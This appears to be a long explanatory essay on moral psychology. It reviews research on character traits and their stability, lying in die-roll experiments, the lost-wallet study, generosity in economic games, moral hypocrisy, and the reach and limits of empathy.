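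The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver offered a more specific explanation in 2005. They argued that people in these experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassment. Someone who rushes next door while a stranger sits calmly risks looking foolish, and people don't realise how strongly this fear affects them. On this account, the stranger's presence affects behaviour through a motive the person already has, so traits still explain part of what people do, though a readiness to leave a woman under a bookcase for fear of embarrassment is hardly a virtue.

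### Mixed traits

The philosopher Christian Miller has built a theory of character from motives like these. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Character*, he thinks most people are neither good enough to be virtuous nor bad enough to be vicious. They have stable "mixed traits" that lead them to behave well in some situations and badly in others. For example, someone with a mixed helping trait might help when they feel guilty or cheerful, but hold back when they fear embarrassment.

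Miller says that a person whose moral behavior varies between situations looks inconsistent only because observers group the situations by outward features. A pattern appears if we group them by how they seem to the person. For example, if a woman helps strangers whenever she is in a good mood and ignores them whenever she is in a bad one, anyone who knows her mood can predict what she will do, but strangers can't rely on her for help.

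A review of Miller's *Character and Moral Psychology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book's theory of mixed traits but doubts that it is informative. Guilt, anger, embarrassment and mood can combine in so many ways that the same combination may seldom recur. Defenders can also adjust the theory to fit any exception. In the reviewers' example, Sara has always been unhelpful in a bad mood, but then starts a job where she wants to make friends and helps everyone whatever her mood. Defenders can add "wants to make friends" to her mixed trait and say that she has always acted in character. The reviewers also imagine Greg, who can be honest only every other time. Nobody would call him honest, even though his behavior follows a perfect pattern.

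The objection is fair against any version of the theory that names the relevant motives only after the fact, but a version that names them in advance could be tested and found false. "People who feel guilty help more" is the kind of claim Ramsey recommends, because it states a condition and gives a rate to measure. Even if Miller is right, his theory gives little support to the view that kindness is natural, since the stable disposition most people have is to be kind under certain conditions.

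### Single acts and long averages

According to the psychologist William Fleeson, people's behavior varies a good deal from one occasion to another, but their averages stay stable over time (Bajwa and Ng, *Character Virtues*, 2025). He treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's behavior. If someone rated Ann's and Ben's kindness every hour for a week on a scale from 1 to 7, Ann's ratings might run from 2 to 7 with an average of 5, and Ben's from 1 to 6 with an average of 4. Ben would be the kinder of the two in many hours, but Ann would probably have the higher average again the next week.

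If honesty on one test correlates with honesty on another at only 0.2, a child's honesty on one is a weak basis for trusting them on the other. Suppose half of all children are honest on each test. Then 60% of those who were honest on the first will be honest on the second, compared with 40% of those who cheated on the first.

Now treat each act as the sum of a person's general tendency and everything peculiar to the occasion. If single acts correlate at r, the general tendency accounts for a share r of the variance and the occasion for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging over k acts leaves the tendency as it was, but divides the variance due to the occasion by k, because lucky and unlucky occasions tend to cancel out. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

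r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.2 and k = 20, it gives 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83.

| Acts in each average | Correlation between two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |

Situationists can therefore cite the top row as evidence that one honest act is a poor guide to the next, and their opponents can cite the lower rows as evidence that people have lasting differences in honesty. Both conclusions are correct. Even knowing a person's average does not make their next act predictable. On the same assumptions, an average over 20 acts correlates with the next single act at only about 0.41, and further observation could not raise this above 0.45, the square root of 0.2.

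An employer hiring a bookkeeper for ten years should care about how the person behaves on average, but a man lying in a doorway depends on one act by whoever happens to pass.

The formula also requires the acts to be comparable samples of one tendency. Twenty observations of honesty at the till could produce an impressive average, but this would be evidence of a local trait, not a global one that extends to honesty in marriage. A high correlation between averages shows that people keep their rank relative to one another, but even the highest-ranked may behave badly much of the time.

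### Recordings and diaries

In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) tried to observe moral conduct over many ordinary occasions. They asked 186 people to wear a small recorder for one or two weekends. It recorded 30 or 50 seconds of sound every 9 to 18 minutes. Research assistants went through 19,063 recordings that contained speech and noted 14 kinds of behaviour, including thanking, apologising, offering help, blaming and bragging.

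People differed widely. On average, they expressed gratitude in 3.2% of their recorded conversations, but one woman did so in 17.5% and 16 people never did. To measure stability, the researchers compared the two weekends of the 84 people who recorded both. Across the 14 behaviours, the average correlation between weekends was 0.47 for 11 women with arthritis, whose weekends were four weeks apart, and 0.52 for 73 adults in a meditation trial, whose weekends were about ten weeks apart. Moral behaviour was at least as stable as the same people's use of prepositions, numbers and other neutral words.

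John Doris, the situationist, was one of the researchers. The result is compatible with his view, since he had always accepted that people behave stably in similar situations. Bollich and colleagues say that they did not test consistency across different situations. Someone may behave similarly on two weekends because of who they are, or because the house, the spouse and the illness are the same. The researchers' list also stretches the word "moral" by including optimism and sarcasm. A sound recorder misses silent acts such as cheating. It also misses motives, since someone who tells the truth gladly sounds the same as someone who struggles to tell it. Bajwa and Ng think that research on virtue neglects motives.

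Even people who know each other well may misjudge these differences. In her dissertation, *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich compared recordings with reports from participants and people close to them. The two kinds of report agreed moderately, but neither matched the recorded behaviour well. A person may therefore have a stable reputation for kindness that is inaccurate.

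The recordings concern acts that demand fairly little of people. In *Personality processes of everyday moral courage*, Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues (2023) studied objecting when someone else does wrong, which can demand more. They prompted 1,108 German adults twice a day for a week to report any norm violation they had witnessed but not been involved in. In all, 678 people described 1,965 incidents. They said they had done something about 647 of them, about a third, usually by speaking to the offender. They were more likely to act when there was a victim and when they knew somebody involved.

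These are people's own accounts, so the true rate of intervention may be lower. Some of the incidents were minor, so it may be harsh to count every silence as a failure. Still, the diaries have an advantage over the classic experiments because many people reported several incidents. Differences between people accounted for 29.5% of the variance in whether they intervened. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, two incidents witnessed by the same person would correlate at about 0.3, not far above the 0.2 in the worked example. Some people speak up more than others, but most of the variation was between incidents in the same person's week.

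Not all the traits that predicted intervention were moral. People who noticed moral issues more readily reported more violations, but they were no more likely to act on the violations they reported. People who tended to make excuses for wrongdoing intervened less. The strongest predictor among the dispositions Baumert and colleagues tested was self-efficacy, a person's general confidence that they can cope with whatever comes up.

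## How honest and generous are people when no one is checking?

Sound recorders miss most cheating, and few people would admit to it in a diary. Economists and psychologists therefore measure how much a group lies without identifying who lied. In the best-known design, people roll a die in private and receive money according to the number they report.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, tried this with students in Zurich. A 1 earned one Swiss franc, a 2 earned two francs, and so on up to five, but a 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so anyone who saw the die afterwards would have learned nothing about the first roll. The 389 students who were taking part for the first time made these claims:

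| Francs claimed | Expected if everyone is honest | Students who claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% |

Suppose that a share x of the students would claim five francs whatever they rolled, and that everyone else told the truth. The five-franc claims would then come from all the would-be liars and a sixth of the others:

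x + (1 − x)/6 = 0.35, so x = 0.22

On this assumption, about 22% of the students were ready to lie. A sixth of them rolled a 5 and didn't need to, so about 18% of all the students reported a false number.

The assumption is too simple, though, because too many students also claimed four francs, so some must have lied without taking the full amount. Claims of four and five francs together exceeded what honest reports would produce by 29 percentage points, so at least 29% of the students reported a false number, allowing for chance in the rolls. Only 6.4% reported a 6, though about 16.7% must have rolled one. From this, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39% of the students were honest. This estimate is based on the students who had the most to gain from lying, so it may leave out some who would have told the truth after a better roll.

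Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that some students lied but claimed only four francs because they wanted to keep a good opinion of themselves. A dislike of seeming greedy explains only a little of this, since 29 of 34 other students took the full five francs when they could simply choose a payment without rolling a die. Claims did not change significantly when the payments were tripled, when the money came from another student, or when sealed envelopes made it impossible to tell who had claimed what. Experience did make a difference, as the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77% among 111 students who took part twice. In more recent experiments, people cheated more when they could have an AI system report the roll for them.

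### Half the people, a quarter of the money

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, participants passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment is one dollar, honest people would average about 50 cents each, people who lied as much as possible would get a dollar, and the participants got about 62 cents. The Zurich students claimed 3.52 francs on average, where honest students would have claimed 2.50, so they took a larger share of the possible gain, about 41%.

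The size of the prize hardly affected how much people lied, at least up to $50, the largest in the review. People who had to report many times lied less, if anything, so the Zurich students' behaviour on their second visit may not be typical.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) reviewed 565 experiments, including some of the same ones, and its results look gloomier. It estimates that about half of participants lie about die rolls, and that a similar share lie when they mark their own arithmetic puzzles or can mislead another player for money. About 30% lie about a coin flip.

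The two reviews are compatible. Gerlach and colleagues estimate the share of people who lie, and their figure for dice is an upper limit because it comes from people who rolled the worst number. Abeler and colleagues measure how much money people gain by lying, and many liars claim only a little extra. Even in Gerlach and colleagues' own data, people claim an average of $4.24 when a die pays a dollar a point. Honest people would average $3.50, and people who lied as much as possible would claim $6.

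There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these averages. Gerlach and colleagues found signs that striking results were more likely to be published. The research blog Data Colada argues that even the coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully. Journals have also retracted several papers on dishonesty after allegations of fraud. The pattern in the die-roll studies is more reliable than the percentages. In country after country, some people claim the maximum payoff, some report a roll that pays nothing, and others lie by a point or two.

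Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to find out what keeps people from lying. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, which made a claim to have won less suspicious, the share of losers who claimed a win rose by almost 30 percentage points. People also lied less when a computer made the draw and the researchers could look up the result. Leading participants to expect more cheating from others made no difference. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

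### Do the same people keep cheating?

Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, gave 1,916 people a chance to cheat on three occasions, up to three years apart. In one task, described in VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*, people wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen, and said whether the two matched. The reward was sometimes money and sometimes getting out of tedious work. Nobody could know who had lied on any one occasion, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how consistently people behaved across occasions. They found strong consistency in most cases.

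Isabel Thielmann says in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* that earlier researchers compared very different situations, while her team deliberately chose similar ones. She warns that nobody can be sure how far a result from one situation applies to another.

In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) gave 63 students three quite different tasks. The students looked for differences between pairs of pictures, half of which were identical, threw balls into a bucket, and held a chin-up for as long as they could. They reported their own scores, while a hidden camera recorded the throws and chin-ups. Only 13% were honest on all three tasks, while 44% exaggerated on one, 27% on two and 16% on all three.

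These counts are weak evidence for Leisge and colleagues' view that the amount of cheating is stable across the tasks. On the three tasks, 59%, 49% and 56% of students exaggerated, so about 16% would have cheated on all three even if cheating on one were unrelated to cheating on another. Some students counted as cheating may also have misremembered a timer by a second.

Both results fit the view of John Doris, who accepts that people have narrow, local traits. Someone who lies about a private lottery will probably lie about a similar one three years later, but that lie is a poor basis for predicting whether they'll exaggerate their chin-up count.

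### Seventeen thousand wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test, on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, theatres, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, said they were in a hurry, and left (Smithsonian Magazine, *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*). The researchers then waited to see whether anyone wrote to the supposed owner.

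Employees reported 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with a modest sum, according to the news site Silicon Canals. The 72% figure on the psychology site PsyBlog is for wallets with a larger sum, which the researchers tried in only three countries. Shaul Shalvi, who studies dishonesty, told Scientific American that employees were more likely to report wallets with money than those without in 38 of the 40 countries.

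If employees cared only about money, they should have kept the fuller wallets more often. Cohn and colleagues attribute the result partly to concern for the owner and partly to people not wanting to see themselves as thieves. Keeping a wallet full of cash feels like theft, not just carelessness as with an empty one. The liars in Zurich behaved similarly when they stopped at four francs.

The test has two weaknesses as a measure of honesty. The people who received the wallets were at work, often in jobs where employers expect them to look after lost property. The researchers also counted emails rather than returned wallets, so an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to call would have counted as not reporting it.

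That was a particular problem for China's result. The South China Morning Post reported that Switzerland ranked first, while China, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia were at the bottom. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and also checked how many wallets they could recover. The Chinese portal NetEase, in *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do the Chinese rank last for honesty?"), reports that across 500 sites in ten cities, only 27.4% of owners received an email, but 77.8% of the wallets were recovered. So in at least half of the cases, staff had kept the wallet safe without emailing the owner.

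NetEase reports that the original researchers accepted this main finding. But they disputed Yang and colleagues' explanation, which linked safekeeping to collectivism, the habit of putting the group before the individual. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn replied that the link came from a mistake in the regression and disappeared once they corrected it. Hung, Yiu and colleagues, in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, later found that people in China report wallets for somewhat different reasons than Cohn and colleagues had proposed.

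The ranking of countries is therefore a poor measure of honesty. The comparison between wallets with and without money is more reliable, because employees in any one country had the same habits about email and lost property in both cases.

### Giving money away

Economists study generosity with games played for real money. In a dictator game, one person receives a sum, say ten dollars, and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. People give away 28% on average, according to a 2011 review by Christoph Engel that Abeler and colleagues cite. More than a third of people give nothing, while about one in six gives half.

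A public goods game tests whether people will contribute to something that benefits everyone. In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens and can keep them or put them in a pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 to each player, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group as a whole receives 1.6. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a free rider who keeps all 20 while the other three put in all of theirs ends up with 44, and the contributors get 24 each.

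Players typically start by contributing around half of their tokens, then give less as the rounds go on. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 Swiss students how much they would contribute for each amount that the others might give. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did. Many conditional cooperators gave a little less than the average of the others. This helps explain the decline, because if everyone tries to give slightly less than average, the average keeps dropping, even when most people are willing to cooperate. Contributions in such games also vary between societies.

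### Confusion and appearances

Some of this apparent kindness is confusion. James Andreoni estimated in 1995 that about half of the cooperation in his public goods experiments came from players who did not understand that they would earn more by keeping their tokens. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues later had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from a gift, and many still gave more when the computers gave more. Contributions in these games therefore probably overstate how much people care about the group.

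A dictator game is simpler, so participants are less likely to be confused. But a person who receives ten dollars and a form asking how much to give away may think they are expected to give. John List tested this in 2007 by adding an option to take money from the other person. In the ordinary version, about 70% of dictators gave something. When they could also take one dollar, about 35% gave, and when they could take up to five dollars, about 10% did.

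Fewer dictators gave money when they could also take it, probably because people avoid the meanest options available. Giving nothing is the worst thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, but it looks quite decent when they could have taken five dollars. Every gift from the ordinary game was still available, so most dictators should have kept giving if they had acted only on how much they wanted the stranger to have. Still, many dictators in the taking games took less than they could, which pure selfishness does not explain.

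In a 2006 study, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes asked people to divide ten dollars with someone else, then let them leave quietly with nine instead. If they left, the other person would never learn that there had been a game. About a third did. This is an odd choice both for someone who cares only about money, who could have kept all ten dollars, and for a kind person, who could have kept nine and given one. The people who left seem to have paid a dollar so that nobody would be disappointed in them. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient would not find out where the money came from anyway.

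In an experiment by Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer, a man who claimed to be in a hurry offered casino chips to people waiting at a Las Vegas bus stop. In some cases, he suggested sharing them with a stranger nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any chips, but people did give when the researchers openly explained the experiment to them.

The psychologist Daniel Batson thought that many people want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. He called this moral hypocrisy. In experiments that he and his colleagues published in 1997, each participant had to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. The instructions said that most people thought flipping a coin was the fairest way to decide, and a coin was provided. In one study, half of the 20 participants flipped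 the coin, and nine of those ten gave themselves the task with the chance of a prize.

A fair coin would produce a result at least that lopsided only about once in 100 sets of ten flips, so some participants must have ignored the coin or reinterpreted it. Nine of the ten who did not flip also took the better task, so flipping the coin made people look fairer but did not change how often they favored themselves. In a later study, Batson's team put a mirror in front of the participants, and those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task only about half the time. The groups were small, but the result suggests that seeing themselves can make people act more fairly, even with no additional outside observer.

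Not all decency is for show. Around two-thirds of people in the quiet-exit experiments stayed, some Zurich students admitted to a worthless roll that nobody could check, and hotel clerks wrote to strangers about wallets they could have emptied. But many people can easily keep a good opinion of themselves by claiming four francs instead of five, or by flipping a coin and ignoring the result. Like Kant's shopkeeper, who was honest because it was good for business, they are honest partly because it benefits them, in their case by protecting their self-respect. When circumstances offer a convincing excuse, they can cheat and still respect themselves.

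### How well do people judge one another?

The University of Zurich reports that in the wallet experiment, many academic economists and members of the public wrongly expected fuller wallets to be returned less often. Alain Cohn's explanation is that "we mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish."

The *World Happiness Report 2025* compared the wallet results with a worldwide poll and concluded that wallets are returned about twice as often as people expect. That ratio is rough because the poll asked about valuables found by a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer, while the researchers handed their wallets to staff at a counter and counted emails. The comparison is better evidence that people underestimate how often wallets are returned than of how much they underestimate it.

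People sometimes underestimate cheating, however. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi paid 41 newcomers to guess what others had claimed in the die-roll experiment. On average they guessed that 28% had claimed five francs, but 35% had, and 12 of the newcomers expected no cheating. Another 19 people who had taken part before guessed 48%. Perhaps they had noticed how tempting it was to cheat, or remembered what they had done themselves.

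People's opinions of themselves are more uniformly flattering. In 2017 Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on various traits. Nearly everyone considered themselves more moral than average. Some of that could be reasonable, since people know more about their own good deeds than about a stranger's. Tappin and McKay tried to separate out this part, and found more unjustified self-praise for moral traits than for sociability or competence. Their method cannot show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else.

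Many people also believe that morality is declining. In 2023, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found this belief in at least 60 countries and in surveys going back at least 70 years. But when surveys asked about current conduct, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, the answers barely changed over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the past seems better than the present because people notice bad behaviour more than good, and because bad memories fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones.

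If people's standards have slipped along with their conduct, they may now call treatment respectful that their grandparents would have found rude. Economic games avoid this problem because researchers count players' choices, not their opinions of those choices. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues reviewed such games among strangers in the United States between 1956 and 2017 and found that cooperation had risen slightly.

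## Do people reliably feel empathy, and for whom?

A hotel clerk who writes to a stranger about a lost wallet may feel for the owner, or may only dislike feeling like a thief. People who believe humans are kind by nature usually have the first explanation in mind, that people feel one another's troubles and therefore want to help.

The word "empathy" covers at least three different responses. *Role of external factors in affect sharing and their neural bases*, a review of brain research, gives the example of watching someone cry. An observer can understand that the person is sad (perspective taking), start to feel sad too (affect sharing), and want to relieve the person's suffering (empathic concern).

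Understanding another person's feelings, sharing them, and caring about the person can each occur without the others. A swindler may understand exactly what a lonely widow hopes for and use it to rob her. A newborn who cries on hearing another baby cry seems to catch the distress without understanding it or wishing to help. A paramedic can care about a screaming patient while staying calm, before anyone knows what is wrong. Sharing can even get in the way of helping, because a person overwhelmed by someone else's pain may mainly want to escape, a reaction psychologists call personal distress. According to *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress rather than empathic concern*, people react this way to images of injury shown too briefly to notice.

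*The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life* reports that the three responses usually occur together in daily life, based on repeated surveys of 246 American adults. Zaki (2016) notes that people who share and understand another person's feelings often feel compelled to help, but this doesn't show whether they help for the other person's sake.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

Abraham Lincoln said he rescued the squealing piglets for his own peace of mind. The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for a way to test that kind of explanation. His empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathy, by which he meant compassion, makes people desire the other person's welfare as an end in itself.

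His test relies on the fact that someone upset by another's suffering can get relief by helping or by leaving. If people help only to calm themselves, fewer should help when leaving is easy. If they want the sufferer to be better off, an easy exit should make little difference, because leaving doesn't help the sufferer.

In 1981 Batson and colleagues showed 44 female students a videotape of an actor, which the students believed was live footage of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Elaine was plainly suffering, and explained after two trials that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch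 eight more trials. To vary how much compassion the students felt, the researchers gave each one a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low compassion) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high compassion) | 91% | 82% |

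When Elaine was unlike them, students behaved as the selfish explanation predicts, and an easy exit cut helping from 64% to 18%. When she was like them, most offered to help whether leaving was easy (91%) or hard (82%). Each condition had only 11 students, so those last two figures differ by a single person, but Batson's group found the same pattern in several further experiments.

This pattern broke down when helping became more painful. In a version published in 1983, the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Students who felt for Elaine now behaved like everybody else, and helped less if they could leave. This is consistent with Batson's hypothesis, since people can sincerely wish to help but wish more strongly to avoid pain. But compassion did not reliably lead to help here, even though the students faced far less pain than Jacklyn Lucas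 suffered when he dived on a grenade. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game*, an exercise in taking the recipient's perspective also failed to make people give away more real money.

### Other explanations of the Elaine result

Stocks and colleagues found in 2009 that people who felt compassion for a victim helped more, even when they expected to forget the victim. The study also varied how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds, which tested an egoist's objection that leaving the room isn't a real escape. On this view, the students who felt for Elaine may have expected to go on thinking about her, as a son would after walking out on his mother in distress.

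The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed two rival explanations. The earlier one, which EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* calls negative state relief, holds that people help to cheer themselves up. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) proposed the later one, "oneness". They accepted that Batson's hypothesis had repeatedly survived tests against selfish alternatives, including the wish to avoid disapproval, guilt or shame, but argued that compassionate people see part of themselves in the other person, so helping the other is partly helping the self. They asked students to imagine the eviction of a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative, and to say how far they would go to help. To measure oneness, they had students choose which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best showed the relationship and rate how readily they would call the two of them "we".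 Once the researchers took account of oneness, compassion no longer predicted how far students said they would go to help.

Batson's group found faults in the method, and compassion mattered again in two experiments that avoided them. There is also a problem with what the circles measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that help is selfish only if the helper believes that she and the other person are literally one individual. A woman saving for her old age is looking after herself, but if she picks two heavily overlapping circles for herself and her sister, she still knows that they are two people. The score may well track closeness, and people may well help those they feel close to, but this doesn't make the help selfish.

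Most of these experiments were small, and so many psychology findings have failed to replicate that the results should be treated with caution. But in 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between compassion and helping in a preregistered study of 680 people. The motive is harder to establish. Batson went to great lengths to convince students that nobody would know if they refused to help, but as the encyclopedia notes, many people believe that God punishes the unkind, so some students may have helped to avoid that punishment. Nobody has properly tested this explanation. The evidence favours but does not prove the modest claim in *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) that people help from several kinds of motive and that compassion supplies an unselfish one.

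### Friends, rivals and strangers

The table also shows that compassion can depend on whether the person suffering seems to share our values. Among students who were free to leave, 91% helped Elaine when a few questionnaire answers suggested that she shared their values, but only 18% helped when the answers suggested that she did not. Her pain on the tape was the same in both cases.

A football shirt can affect whether people help a stranger. In 2005 Mark Levine and colleagues had an actor slip and clutch his ankle in front of Manchester United supporters crossing an English university campus. When he wore a Manchester United shirt, 12 of 13 supporters helped. When he wore the shirt of Liverpool, their great rivals, 3 of 10 did, about the same rate as for a plain shirt (4 of 12). In a second study, the researchers first got supporters to think about what they had in common with other football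 fans. Then 7 of 10 helped the man in a Liverpool shirt and 8 of 10 helped him in a United shirt, but only 2 of 9 helped him in a plain one. The samples are tiny, and the researchers measured helping rather than feelings. Still, the second study suggests that people can quite easily be led to include rivals in the group they help, while still leaving others out.

In a 2010 study that looked at feelings more directly, Grit Hein and colleagues scanned the brains of football fans in Zurich while other men received painful shocks. A brain region that is active when people are in pain themselves responded more strongly when the victim supported the same club as the fan. The stronger a fan's response, the more likely he was to take on part of the victim's pain.

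People mostly empathise with those very close to them rather than with strangers, according to *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, in which participants reported about nine opportunities to empathise a day. This roughly fits David Hume's picture of affection as strong within the household and nearly absent beyond it. Participants also empathised with happy feelings three times as often as with unhappy ones.

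People also withdraw empathy from those who have treated them badly. In 2006, Tania Singer and colleagues had 32 volunteers play a money game with two actors, one fair and one unfair, then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful shocks. Both men and women responded to the fair player's pain. The men responded much less to the unfair player's pain, and their brain areas linked with reward became more active, especially in men who said they wanted revenge. A scan is only indirect evidence of a feeling, and with 16 people of each sex, the difference between men and women may not be real. It is much easier to believe that people feel less for those they think deserve to suffer. This matters for conduct because people who hurt others very often believe their victims deserve it.

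People sometimes feel more empathy for animals than for other humans. Jack Levin, Arnold Arluke and Leslie Irvine gave 256 students an invented news report about a beating with a baseball bat, and varied the victim. Students felt more empathy for a baby, a puppy or a grown dog than for an adult human. The victim's helplessness seems to matter more than its species, at least when the animal is a pet. Farm animals get less sympathy. In a 2010 experiment by Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian, people who had just eaten dried beef thought fewer kinds of animal deserved moral concern than people who had just eaten nuts did. This is only one modest experiment, but it is consistent with how easily people who love dogs eat pigs.

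### One child or millions

Psychologists long taught that people give more to a single victim with a name and a face than to many victims. In the best-known experiment, which Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who had just earned five dollars could donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, as if the statistics had reduced their sympathy.

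This result has not held up. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one attempt to replicate it, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found an effect of 0.000. In a related 2005 experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov concluded that identifying victims increases giving only when there is a single victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for this claim either. An earlier review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the published studies and found a correlation of about 0.05, which would make the effect real but hardly noticeable.

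People don't seem to respond sensibly to the number of victims. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The payments were hypothetical, and few people have a considered price for a bird, but the average rose by only a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Even if people don't care less about a million victims than about one, as the Rokia experiment suggested they do, they may still not care much more.

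Of the four tests, empathy does worst on the one about who receives it. How strongly people feel it depends on how similar and close the sufferer is to them, how helpless the sufferer is, and how the sufferer has behaved in the past. The number of people suffering hardly affects it.

### Two decks of cards

Participants in the experiments described so far could not choose whether to meet the victim, but people outside the laboratory often can. They can cross the road before they reach a beggar, or change the channel when a charity appeal comes on.

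*Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, 2019) describes a card game, the empathy selection task, that tests whether people choose to feel empathy. In each of 40 rounds, participants pick from one of two decks and then see a photograph of a person, who in the first studies was a child refugee. If they pick from one deck, they are instructed to feel what the child is feeling and write a sentence about it. If they pick from the other, they are instructed to stay objective and write a sentence about the child's age and sex. A timer makes both tasks take equally long, and participants are not asked to donate.

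Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck 35.5% of the time. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2% with each round of the game, which would cut them by more than half over 40 rounds.

Cameron and colleagues think that people avoided the empathy deck because empathy takes mental effort. Participants rated empathy as more demanding and more unpleasant, and felt that they were worse at it. They avoided the deck just as much when the faces were happy, which suggests that they weren't protecting themselves from sadness. They also weren't avoiding emotion in general, since they preferred rating how a picture made them feel to rating how it made someone else feel. In two of the studies, the researchers gave people false scores after a practice round. Those told that they were better at empathy than 95% of others didn't avoid the deck, choosing it about half the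 time (48% and 51%). Those told that they were average chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

The task may make people look colder than they are. The participants were online workers, the faces belonged to strangers they could not help, and nothing depended on their empathy. People who avoid the effort of empathy under those conditions might still make it for a sick friend. Cameron says in Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others When They Feel It's a Lot of Effort* that compassion for family may come more easily than compassion for strangers. In later experiments by Amanda Ferguson, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht, people picked the empathy deck more often when it paid better, which suggests that they had been able to empathise all along. Participants in one of the original studies would, on average, have accepted $1.61 for an objective round instead of $2 for an empathic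 one, giving up only 39 cents to avoid empathy, though the money was hypothetical.

There is also good evidence that most people feel compassion when they do encounter suffering. Experimenters often ask some participants to imagine a victim's feelings and others to stay detached. Pooled results show that people given no instructions already feel concern. Asking them to imagine the victim's feelings adds little to it, but asking them to stay detached lowers it by almost half a standard deviation.

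Both findings can be true, because deciding whether to approach a suffering person is different from reacting to one. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman observed both outside an American supermarket, where Salvation Army collectors stood at one or both of the main doors. When the collectors said "please give", many more people gave, and many others went round to the door without a collector. Like the people who paid a dollar to leave a dictator game quietly, these shoppers seem to have known how they would react. So compassion is fairly dependable when people cannot avoid seeing someone's suffering, and much less dependable when they can.

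### What people report about themselves

The standard questionnaire on empathy asks people how well statements such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" describe them. *How individual differences in empathy predict moments of empathy in everyday life* (2025) compared scores on questionnaires of this type with 7,343 short surveys that 246 American adults completed during their daily lives. The scores predicted daily empathy only weakly. They explained 3% of the variation in how far people shared someone's emotion (a correlation of about 0.17) and, at best, 15% of the variation in how good people felt they were at empathising on a given occasion. Predictions usually improved when the researchers also considered whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

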